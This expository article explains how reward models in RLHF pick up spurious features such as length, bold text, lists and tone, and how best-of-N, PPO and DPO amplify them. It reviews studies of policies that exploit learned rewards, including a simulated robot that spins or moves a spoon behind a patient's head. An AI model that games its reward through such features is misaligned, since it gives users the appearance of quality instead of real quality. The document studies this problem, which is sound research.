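# Spurious correlations in reward models and their effect on best-of-N sampling, PPO and DPO

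## Reward models and the three ways of optimising against them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how good people would find the response. Developers of large language models need such estimates because many of the qualities they want in an answer, such as helpfulness or tact, cannot be calculated with a formula or checked against an answer key. But people can compare two answers and pick the better one, and a network can learn to predict their picks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well.

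A reward model can predict human choices from the wrong evidence. If annotators tended to choose longer answers, the model may learn to reward length itself. The correlation between length and preference is then spurious, because it holds in the training data even though length does not make an answer better. This error may do little damage while the model only ranks answers like those in its training data. It matters more when a developer optimises for the score, because any method that searches for high-scoring answers will also find answers that score highly for the wrong reason.

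### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt x, the response the annotator chose (y⁺) and the one the annotator rejected (y⁻). In the usual procedure, a language model that can already follow instructions writes both responses and human labellers choose between them (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). AI judges now do much of this labelling. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most of the popular datasets for training a language model directly on preferences use labels from a frontier model.

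To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that a judge chooses item i over item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

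The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training looks for the network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average, over all pairs, of the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

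The loss is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores. It drops to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if the chosen response trails by two. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts the language model's final internal state into one number. Lambert reports that developers mostly train it for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

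The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves it unchanged, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself, and the loss does not require scores for different prompts to be comparable. The loss also contains no information about why the annotator preferred a response. Any feature that helps separate chosen from rejected responses can lower it, which is how spurious features gain weight.

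The standard test of a reward model is its in-distribution accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs from the same source as the training pairs for which r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻). Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use this measure for ordinary reward quality in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy depends only on which response scored higher, not on the size of the gap, and this limitation matters once an optimiser acts on the scores.

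### Core features, spurious features and the true reward

Suppose a user asks what year the Berlin Wall fell. One answer is "1989". Another restates the question, gives the same year, and then repeats it in a closing sentence. Correctness, which both answers share, is a core feature, meaning a property that makes a response better. The second answer's extra length is a spurious feature, because it may predict preference in the training data but doesn't make the response better. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* gives verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as examples of spurious features. Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy.

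In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) formalise the distinction by describing each response as a list of core (their word is "causal") and spurious features. They assume invariance, meaning that human preferences stay the same when only the spurious features change. Their own example fits this assumption poorly, because it concerns annotators who favour longer or more formal answers even when the content is equally good. They reply that a feature may influence annotators and still be spurious, because it should not determine how the model behaves after training. Whether a feature counts as spurious therefore depends partly on a judgement about what a good answer is.

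Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, offer a definition that relies less on intention. On a given distribution of prompts and responses, a feature is spurious if it adds no information about the expected quality of a response once the prompt and the other features are known. Length often does not meet this definition, because a longer answer sometimes contains a step that the shorter one left out. Lamparth and colleagues accept that length may then count as relevant, and they add that which features cause quality and which only accompany it cannot be fully determined from preference data alone. The split into core and spurious features is therefore a simplification that works well for padding but less well for length in general.

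The reward model's output is the proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to measure is the true reward. The two answers about the Berlin Wall have the same true reward, but their proxy rewards may differ. Nobody can measure the true reward directly, so experiments often use a larger "gold" reward model in its place. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward stalls or falls.

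### The KL-regularised objective

Developers who train against a reward model do not start from nothing. They start from a capable language model, the reference policy, and usually try to keep the result near it. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for whatever selects actions; here it means the language model whose answers developers select or train.) The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With π for the current policy and π₀ for the reference policy, it is

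KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ].

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability, and it grows as the current policy concentrates on responses that were rare under the reference policy. For example, if the current policy produces only responses that made up a tenth of the reference policy's probability mass, and makes each of them ten times as likely, the divergence is about 2.3 nats.

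The KL-regularised objective subtracts this distance from the reward, at a price β per nat:

maximise over π: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, because a policy trained only to maximise reward could end up producing just a few high-scoring answers. The first reason matters for spurious features because a score that is roughly right for ordinary answers may be badly wrong for unusual ones.

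The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one, so the optimal policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(reward/β). The smaller β is, the further the optimal policy moves from the reference policy towards high-scoring responses. Suppose the plain and padded answers about the Berlin Wall are equally likely under the reference policy, and the reward model scores the padded answer 0.5 points higher. The optimal policy then makes the padded answer 1.6 times as likely as the plain one at β = 1, and about 148 times as likely at β = 0.1. The two answers have the same true reward, so this shift comes entirely from an error in the score.

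Under the formula, a response the reference policy could never produce also stays impossible, whatever its score. A constant added to all the scores for one prompt cancels in Z(x), just as it does in the Bradley–Terry loss. But doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still lead to different policies. Both models would have the same accuracy on any set of test pairs.

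Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. They reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and these rewards are less prone to overoptimisation. This reason for dropping the penalty does not apply to a learned reward model.

### Best-of-N, PPO and DPO

In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the highest-scoring response is returned. The policy's weights don't change, so the method requires no further training, but every answer requires generating N responses. N controls how strong the selection is, and therefore how far the returned responses move from the policy's usual ones in KL divergence, so there is no β to set. Lambert describes a close relative, rejection sampling, in which the developer collects the winning responses over many prompts and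 fine-tunes the language model on them, which builds the effect of the selection into its weights.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy's weights. It takes in a set of prompts, a reward model, the policy, a frozen copy of the policy as reference, and a value network, which learns to predict how much reward is still to come at each point in a response. In each round the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty. It then computes the advantage A of each token (a word or piece of a word), which is the amount by which the outcome beat the value network's prediction. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep any one update small, PPO tracks the ratio ρ between a token's new probability and its probability when the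 policy wrote the response, and maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so an update gains nothing by changing a token's probability further once ρ has passed the edge of that band in the desired direction. The updated policy then writes fresh responses, and the cycle repeats. The trained policy needs only one attempt per answer. Clipping limits the change within a round, but many small clipped steps can still take the policy far from the reference policy, so the KL penalty limits the total distance. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) differs from PPO in having no value network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage by comparing its score with the group's average.

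Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, takes in a fixed set of preference pairs, a reference policy and a value of β. It uses no separate reward model and, in its basic form, generates no responses during training. Rearranging the solution of the KL-regularised objective expresses the reward through the policy itself, as the implicit reward

r̂(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ],

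apart from a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. DPO puts this quantity into the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) ).

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference policy. The log-ratios between the trained policy and the reference policy act as an implicit reward model. Training without an explicit reward model does not protect DPO from spurious correlations. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified setting in which core and spurious features both contribute to the difference in implicit reward, so DPO can lower its loss by using either.

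The source of the labels affects what a DPO experiment can show. In the original procedure, people label the pairs, and the policy learns whatever regularities their choices contain, good or bad. In Pathmanathan and Huang's version, the starting model writes two responses to each prompt, a reward model marks the higher-scoring one as chosen, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The policy then indirectly learns from the reward model's errors as well. Strictly speaking, only this second method optimises against a separate reward model, so only here could a better reward model improve the outcome. With human-labelled pairs, a fix has to change the pairs or the DPO training itself.

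### The audit distribution and the policy-induced distribution

Every statement about how well a reward model works refers to some collection of prompts and responses. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two such collections. The audit distribution is the fixed collection used to test the reward model, such as a public benchmark, held-out preference pairs or a sample of the reference policy's responses. The policy-induced distribution contains the same kind of prompts, with the responses that a given policy produces. It changes whenever the policy changes, and optimisation moves the policy towards high scores.

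A reward model can look sound on the audit distribution and fail on the policy-induced distribution. For example, a score might ignore length for answers under 300 words and climb steadily beyond that. If nearly all the answers in the audit distribution are short, a test for length bias will find none, and the few long answers will barely affect accuracy. Optimising against the same score favours long answers, so the policy-induced distribution fills up with cases that the audit hardly covered. Lamparth and colleagues therefore treat a reward model's reliance on a feature as a quantity that depends on both the score and the distribution, so the same network can show a different reliance when measured on different responses.

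This gap arises differently in each method. Best-of-N draws every candidate from the unchanged policy, but it returns the highest-scoring ones, which may be far from typical. PPO repeatedly uses the reward model to score responses from the latest policy, and these move steadily away from the reward model's training data. Standard DPO fits its existing preference pairs without any new labels, and the finished policy's responses appear only when someone samples from it.

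## How preference training gives weight to a spurious feature

Suppose every pair in a preference dataset contains two answers whose lengths differ by exactly 100 tokens, and the longer answer wins 60% of the time. A developer fits the simplest possible reward model, r = w × length, with length in units of 100 tokens. The longer answer then leads by w in every pair, and the average Bradley–Terry loss is

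−0.6 · log σ(w) − 0.4 · log σ(−w).

This loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the observed share, σ(w) = 0.6, so the fitted weight is w = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405 per unit. The model makes no systematic error on data like its training data, because it gives the longer answer a 60% chance of winning and that answer does win 60% of the time.

The same weight gives an answer that is 1,000 tokens longer than its rival a lead of 10 × 0.405 = 4.05, which corresponds to a 98% chance of being preferred. Each extra 100 tokens multiplies the odds by 1.5, so 1,000 tokens multiply them by about 58. No pair in the data had a length gap anywhere near that large, so the model is extrapolating from a mild skew in the training data to near-certainty. Compared with the reference policy, a policy optimised against this score at β = 1 would make the long answer about 58 times as likely relative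 to the short one.

The 60% may arise because annotators like longer answers or because longer answers are more often correct. A reward model whose only input is length cannot distinguish these explanations, so the analysis also needs a core feature.

### Mean bias and correlation leakage

Let the reward be r = w_c · c + w_s · s, where c is a core feature such as correctness and s is a spurious one such as length. For each preference pair, Δc and Δs are the chosen response's values of c and s minus the rejected response's. The reward margin between the chosen and rejected responses is then w_c · Δc + w_s · Δs.

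In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya and colleagues work out which weights the Bradley–Terry loss produces. They study DPO with a log-linear policy, in which the logarithm of a response's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a normalising term. The implicit reward is then a weighted sum too, so the same mathematics applies to a linear reward model.

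At the start of training all margins are zero and every pair pulls on the weights with equal strength. The weight on length therefore moves in the direction of the average Δs, and if chosen answers are longer on average, length gains weight at the very first step. Later steps could in principle undo this. To find where training settles, Moya and colleagues assume that margins stay small enough to replace the logistic curve with a straight line, an approximation that is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1. With one core and one spurious feature, their solution reduces to

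w_s = 2 · (A · m_s − B · m_c) / (A · D − B²).

Here m_c and m_s are the averages of Δc and Δs, A and D are the averages of their squares, and B is the average of the product Δc · Δs. With no core feature in the model, the formula becomes 2 · m_s / D. In the length example, m_s is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and D is 1, so the formula gives 0.4, close to the exact value of 0.405.

The numerator contains two mechanisms. The term with m_s is mean bias. Chosen responses have more of the spurious feature on average, so spurious differences predict the winner directly. The term with B is correlation leakage. Spurious differences correlate with core differences and, as Moya and colleagues describe it in *Selective Tie Learning*, inherit their predictive signal.

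Because of the minus sign, the weight on length depends on how far the average length lead differs from the lead that correctness already explains. Suppose A = D = 1, m_c = 0.2 and B = 0.5, so more correct answers tend to be longer. From the correctness lead alone, we would expect an average length lead of (B / A) · m_c = 0.1. If chosen answers are longer by 0.2 on average, the weight on length is +0.27. If chosen and rejected answers have the same average length, the weight is −0.27, and the model penalises length. If chosen answers are longer by 0.1 on average, the two terms cancel and the weight is zero.

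*Spurious Correlation Learning* proves that either mechanism "generically" produces a non-zero spurious weight, which allows for exact cancellation in exceptional cases. In one important exception, annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model on correctness alone, and the reward model observes correctness without error. The length difference between preferred and rejected responses is then exactly what correctness predicts, so the fit gives length no weight, however strongly the two features correlate. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves a parallel result for ordinary linear regression. When the labels depend only on the core features and the fit has no regularisation (no penalty on large weights), the expected reliance on the spurious features is zero.

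Correlation alone is therefore not enough to give a spurious feature weight. Something must also keep the core feature from accounting for the preferences on its own. The most obvious candidate is that reward models have to infer correctness from text, and they make errors. If the numbers of the cancelling case stay the same, but the model's estimate of correctness carries independent error as large as the correctness differences themselves, A rises from 1 to 2 and the weight on length rises from 0 to 0.11. If the model can't judge correctness at all, the weight rises to 0.20. In this case length gets weight because it helps predict correctness, and it gets more weight the worse the model judges correctness.

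Regularisation has a similar effect. Bombari and Mondelli show that penalising large weights brings back reliance on the spurious feature. At the penalty that gives the lowest in-distribution test loss, this reliance is positive and still increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out data from the same source will therefore accept some spurious reliance, because it improves predictions on that data. Their proof covers regression with squared error, not preference pairs, so it supports the point for reward models only by analogy.

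### More data, and what survives a distribution shift

All the quantities in the formula are averages over the distribution the training pairs come from. More pairs from that distribution give better estimates of these averages but don't change them. In the length example, the fitted weight converges to 0.405 rather than to zero, with a standard error of about 0.2 for 100 pairs, 0.02 for 10,000 and 0.002 for a million.

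Moya and colleagues turn this into a bound on how far a trained model falls short of the best possible one when deployed on data from another distribution. The shortfall has two parts. One comes from estimating the weights on a finite sample of n pairs and, apart from a small contribution from regularisation, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The other comes from the difference between the distributions and does not depend on n.

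They also tested the prediction in a setting where the linear theory no longer applies. They generated core and spurious features, passed them through a random nonlinear function, and trained a small neural network on the output with the DPO loss. On test pairs with the spurious correlation reversed, the network ranked about 25% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. According to the post that accompanied the paper, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, this figure did not improve as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

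A spurious weight is fixed once training ends, so it persists under distribution shift even when the correlation that produced it has gone. If the length model is applied to new data in which longer answers win only half the time, it still adds 0.405 per unit of length. Its average loss rises from 0.673 to 0.714, which is worse than the 0.693 of a model that ignores length. If longer answers lose 60% of the time, the loss rises to 0.754. To a first approximation, the damage is proportional to the weight multiplied by the change in the average spurious difference. The weight is therefore harmless while the correlation holds, and it helps if the correlation grows stronger.

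Moya and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, to choose the better of two hotels. Attributes such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Others, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, had no effect on quality but correlated with it at 0.99 in the training data. The model chose correctly in 92% of held-out cases with the correlation intact, 74% with it removed and 64% with it reversed, although the useful attributes were available in all three tests. Accuracy stayed above 50% under reversal, so the model had evidently learned something from the useful attributes, but not enough to prevent the spurious ones from causing errors. The near-perfect correlation makes this a severe test, and ordinary preference data may well produce a smaller drop.

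### Many rewards fit the same comparisons

The formula for w_s is undefined when A · D = B², because the denominator is then zero. This happens when the core and spurious differences are proportional across all pairs. Suppose that in every pair the chosen answer leads by one unit of correctness and one unit of length. A reward with weight 1 on correctness, a reward with weight 1 on length and a reward with weight 0.5 on each all give a margin of 1 on every pair. They therefore have the same loss, and the same accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind. Their margins differ only on pairs that the data does not contain. For example, if a correct answer is compared with a wrong one that is one unit longer and one unit less correct, the three margins are +1, −1 and 0.

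Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when even unlimited data of the given kind cannot determine it. Lamparth and colleagues stress that rewards learned from preferences are non-identifiable at any sample size. In practice, two features rarely agree on every pair. But when they nearly always agree, the evidence about which one matters comes from the few pairs where they disagree, and a few mislabelled pairs can outweigh it.

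The same doubt applies to the shape of the reward. Suppose every pair in the length example compares a 300-token answer with a 400-token one. The comparisons then determine only one fact about length, that 400 tokens should score 0.405 more than 300. A reward that keeps rising with length fits this perfectly, as does one that levels off at 400 tokens or one that falls steeply after 500. The 98% prediction for a much longer answer came entirely from assuming that the reward is linear in length.

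The preference data doesn't determine how much weight each feature gets, so this depends on the training procedure. For example, suppose training penalizes large weights, and length differences are numerically three times as large as correctness differences in every pair. With the smallest weights that fit the data, length contributes 90% of the margin, because a feature with larger differences needs less weight to produce the same margin. Bombari and Mondelli make a related connection in their regression setting, where they measure the "simplicity" of a spurious feature by how much it varies along its strongest direction. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest that such easy features in real reward models come from the language model's internal representation, which already encodes irrelevant signals that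 the final layer can use to compute the score.

### The causal path from a spurious feature to the score

A causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, helps to distinguish how the labels arise from how the score arises. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) draw the graph for the labels in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Core features determine the true reward, which, together with human bias and noise, determines which option a person prefers. No arrow runs from the spurious features to the true reward, but they may still correlate with the core features, either because they share a cause or because of how the data were collected. For example, a more capable model may write answers that are both more accurate and longer.

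Yang and colleagues draw a causal graph for the learned score. The prompt and response produce causal factors, which carry the information needed to judge quality, and non-causal factors, such as length. In a standard reward model, both kinds of factor affect the score, and optimisation can exploit the effect of the non-causal ones.

Yang and colleagues express the goal as statistical independence between the score and the non-causal factors, which is too strict if taken literally. If correct answers are longer on average, a perfect reward model that scores only correctness will also give longer answers higher scores on average, so its scores will not be statistically independent of length. Their explanation in words, that the score should be insensitive to non-causal attributes, is a better target. Under that definition, changing only the length of an answer should not change its score.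 Counterfactual pairs, which differ in one chosen feature and otherwise match as closely as possible, can test this.

### Two controlled demonstrations

Tien and colleagues did an early systematic study of the problem, using simulated robots instead of language models. In three tasks, they knew the true reward function and used it to label pairs of robot trajectories. They trained a small neural network on 52,326 of these pairs to learn the reward, then trained one robot policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

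| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the policy that failed on the true reward scored higher on the learned reward than the successful policy did (277 to 124 in the feeding task), so weak optimisation can't explain the failures.

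The reaching robot folded its arm and spun at high speed. Angular velocity had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training data, so the learned reward contained a small bonus for it. The robot spun much faster than in any training trajectory, which turned the small bonus into a large one, just as 1,000 extra tokens do in the length example. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and velocities, the robot performed much better.

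This remedy did not help in the feeding task, where the network misused a core feature, the distance between spoon and mouth. It had learned to reward a smaller signed difference in position instead of a smaller absolute difference. In nearly all training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the two measures agree. A robot that minimised the signed difference moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Sorting features into core and spurious ones would not have caught this mistake.

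Other variants support the idea that a spurious feature gets more weight when the core feature is hard to read. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included the food particles, and 4% when they did not. Without that information, the reward model put more weight on a joint angle and on arm movements that did not affect the true reward. In the scratching task, more data and a larger network did not produce a working policy. Performance improved sharply once the reward model received an explicit signal that a scratch had occurred, even though the earlier inputs already contained all the information needed to compute that signal.

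The robot experiments used small networks and hand-picked inputs, whereas a language model starts with far more knowledge. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, tested for a similar error in a reward model built on Gemma-2b, a language model with about two billion parameters. The task was to find the odd one out in a list of five foods, such as an apple among four desserts. They drew the foods from five categories and trained each reward model on 1,000 lists in which the four matching items always came from the same category. When that category was desserts, "choose the item that doesn't match the others" and "choose the item that isn't a dessert" both gave the right answer on every training list, but only the first rule works when the four matching items are fruits or sauces.

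Over all 20 combinations of a training category and a different test category, the reward models averaged 32% accuracy on the new lists, where guessing gives 20%. Accuracy ranged from 9% for a model trained on fruits and tested on snacks to 71% for one trained on vegetables and tested on fruits. Wu and Choudhury attribute the failures to rules like "not a dessert". A model that followed only such a rule would score about 15% on new categories, because it would pick the wrong item whenever the odd one out came from its training category and would otherwise have to guess among five equal scores. The reward models did somewhat better than that, so they had probably learned a little of the general rule too.

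Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL, raised the average to 56%. It adds unlabelled lists from the new category and trains the language model to represent old and new lists so similarly that a second network cannot tell them apart. Training with the preference loss continues on the labelled lists. The added lists don't show which answers are right, so they can make the model more likely to learn the right rule but can't guarantee it. Wu and Choudhury describe a case where DIAL could still fail. If the training lists contain fruits with one vegetable and the new lists contain vegetables with one fruit, the model can match fruits to fruits and vegetables to vegetables across the two sets, and keep the rule "not a fruit".

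## Which spurious features reward models favour, and how they are measured

In the experiments with simulated robots and food lists, the experimenters knew which features were spurious because they had designed the tasks. With a reward model trained on tens of thousands of ordinary preference pairs, researchers have to infer what the model rewards from the scores it gives to selected responses, and the result depends heavily on how they select them. For length, the best-studied feature, the same reward model can appear to favour long answers under one method and penalise them under another.

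### Correlating the score with a feature

The easiest method is to score a large set of responses and calculate how strongly the score correlates with a feature such as word count. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means the two do not rise or fall together. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and score for a standard reward model trained on the Skywork preference data, a public collection behind many open reward models. The chosen responses in that data were shorter on average than the rejected ones. The paper concludes that training with the Bradley–Terry objective itself tends to make reward models favour longer responses.

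A correlation between length and reward doesn't establish that a reward model favours length, because the longer responses may also be better. Differences between prompts can also produce a correlation. Suppose one prompt asks for a date and another for an essay. The two date answers have 20 and 40 words and score 1.0 and 0.8, while the two essays have 500 and 600 words and score 3.0 and 2.8. The shorter answer scores higher on each prompt, yet across all four answers the score rises with length. The Bradley–Terry loss does not make scores comparable between prompts, so the gap between the dates and the essays may mean nothing.

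The correlation between length and score can be much stronger when answers to different prompts are pooled than among answers to the same prompt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, scored 64 answers to each of several hundred everyday instructions with five reward models. The correlation averaged 0.32 in absolute value across the pooled answers but only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt, where it was negative for one of the models.

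A single correlation coefficient also doesn't show the shape of the relationship between length and reward. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fitted a flexible curve to the scores of their own reward model. The score rose almost linearly with length for short responses, flattened for longer ones, and in some cases fell slightly for the longest. A model with this curve could show a strong length correlation on short answers and none on long ones.

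### Pairs that differ in one feature

Counterfactual pairs keep the prompt the same and reduce differences in quality. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected responses containing an element such as bold text or a list, then made a second version of each with the element removed. They built 200 pairs for each element and counted how often the version with the element scored higher, treating ties as half a win. If the element doesn't affect a model's scores, the win rate should be near 50%, give or take about 7 points for chance. The table shows the win rates, in percent, for GPT-4 as a judge and for four of the open models they tested.

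| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| FsfairX (standard reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias (FsfairX after debiasing) | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM (combines several quality scores) | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
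| Zephyr (implicit reward of a DPO policy) | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 21.0 |

The effect of formatting varies between models. Adding emojis made GPT-4 more likely to prefer a response but made FsfairX less likely to. ArmoRM was neutral about lists but almost always scored the bold version higher. OffsetBias is FsfairX retrained on data designed to remove several other biases, yet the preference for lists rose from 68.5% in FsfairX to 84% in OffsetBias.

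Like accuracy, a win rate ignores the size of the gap between two scores. If bold text added only 0.01 points to every score, the bold version would win all 200 pairs, but the bonus would rarely change the ranking of two answers that differ in quality. The high win rates for bold therefore show that the bias is consistent, but not how much an optimiser could gain from it.

People like some of these elements too. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots, winning responses averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Zhang and colleagues found that human voters also favoured bold text, lists and exclamation marks, usually less strongly than GPT-4 did, but did not favour emojis or links. These comparisons of winning and losing responses are correlational, so they don't establish that the features caused the wins.

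Zhang and colleagues also deleted all responses with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the version with a list always won. The reward model's win rate for lists rose from 51% without the added pairs to 71.5% when they made up 0.14% of the data and 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, adding 0.7% of such pairs raised the win rate from 57.5% to 88%.

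The linear formula from the previous section helps explain how so few pairs can matter. If a feature differs in only 0.14% of pairs and always favours the winner, the average difference m_s and the average squared difference D are both 0.0014. With no core feature in the model, the weight 2 · m_s / D is 2, the same as if the feature differed in every pair. Rarity therefore does not reduce the weight as long as no pairs favour the opposite direction. A short training run may still stop before the weight reaches its full value.

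### Changing the wording and keeping the meaning

A related method alters a whole test pair in ways that should not affect which response is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such transformations to RewardBench, a widely used set of test pairs. Some were natural, such as paraphrases, typos or a translation into Spanish and back. Others were odd, such as ten quotation marks around each text, or adversarial, such as the comment "# bad" after each line of the better program.

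They compared rankings before and after the change and gave less weight to the raw scores. Adding ten quotation marks to a response makes it uglier without changing its meaning, so a lower score may be justified. But when both responses get the same quotation marks, their ranking should stay the same.

A reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way fell from 93.6% to 78.3% accuracy on chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by about 5 points in each category, so most of the loss came from the less natural changes. The leading public reward models also lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance.

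One of the transformations revealed a flaw in RewardBench. In every mathematics pair, the final answer is in a box in the correct solution and under a heading marked "Answer" in the wrong one. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of its score on the original pairs evidently came from recognising the format.

The format swap worked because it moved a feature from one response to the other. A transformation that adds the same feature to both responses can miss a spurious bonus, because a fixed bonus raises both scores equally and doesn't change their order. Rankings that stay the same when punctuation is added to both responses are therefore weak evidence that a model ignores punctuation. If paraphrasing changes the rankings, the model is fragile, but the test can't identify which feature is responsible because a paraphrase changes many features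 at once.

### Rewriting twice to cancel the rewriter's style

Features such as sentiment and complexity run through the whole response, so they are harder to remove than bold text. Researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite the response with only that feature changed, but the model tends to change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with film reviews. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it began with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the errors. In one example the original scored −7.6 and the rewrite −5.6, so starting with a vowel seemed to lower the score by 2 points.

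Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite back again and compare the two rewritten versions. The second rewrite of the same review began with a vowel, had no typing errors and scored −5.6. The estimated effect was then −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is what one would expect for such an irrelevant feature. In general, for responses that originally have the feature, RATE averages

score(rewritten without the feature, then with it again) − score(rewritten without the feature),

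and for the others it does the same in the opposite order. Over the full set of reviews, its estimate stayed near zero as the typing errors became more frequent. Simple averages and single rewrites drifted further and further from zero. The method is cheap, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The proof that RATE gives the right answer on average assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature under study. The first assumption is questionable for length. A rewriter has to leave something out to shorten an answer, but may add padding or new details to lengthen it, so the side effects probably differ.

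RATE gave much smaller effects for length than a simple comparison of long and short responses did when applied to several leading reward models. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. They also found that OffsetBias had improved less on length than it seemed to, and that it may have begun to penalise complexity. If longer answers tend to be better, we would expect a smaller effect once content is held constant, and a preference for length may not be a fault.

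### With correctness fixed, does length change the score?

People often have good reason to want a longer answer. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide response quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response and usually grows with length. They argue that judges favour longer answers because those answers contain more information.

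Their experiments used GPT-4 as both writer and judge. GPT-4 preferred responses it had written to be detailed over its ordinary ones, and its ordinary ones over its concise ones. But repeating a response three times, or filling it with broad, unrelated details, reduced its win rate to below 50%, so length alone does not explain GPT-4's preference. More detail does not always match what people prefer, either. In one of their examples, a user asked whether a tweet was offensive, and GPT-4 picked the long answer while people picked the short one. These results concern a language model acting as judge, and a trained reward model might behave differently.

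Attempts to remove length from reward models also suggest that some of its influence is legitimate. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Bu and others in which two methods of suppressing length each lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Zhao and colleagues interpret such losses differently. The chosen response was the longer one in 58% of their test pairs, so a model could reach 58% accuracy by always picking the longer response, and will lose accuracy on those pairs if it stops doing so. Accuracy would drop under either interpretation, so it can't be used alone to tell which is correct.

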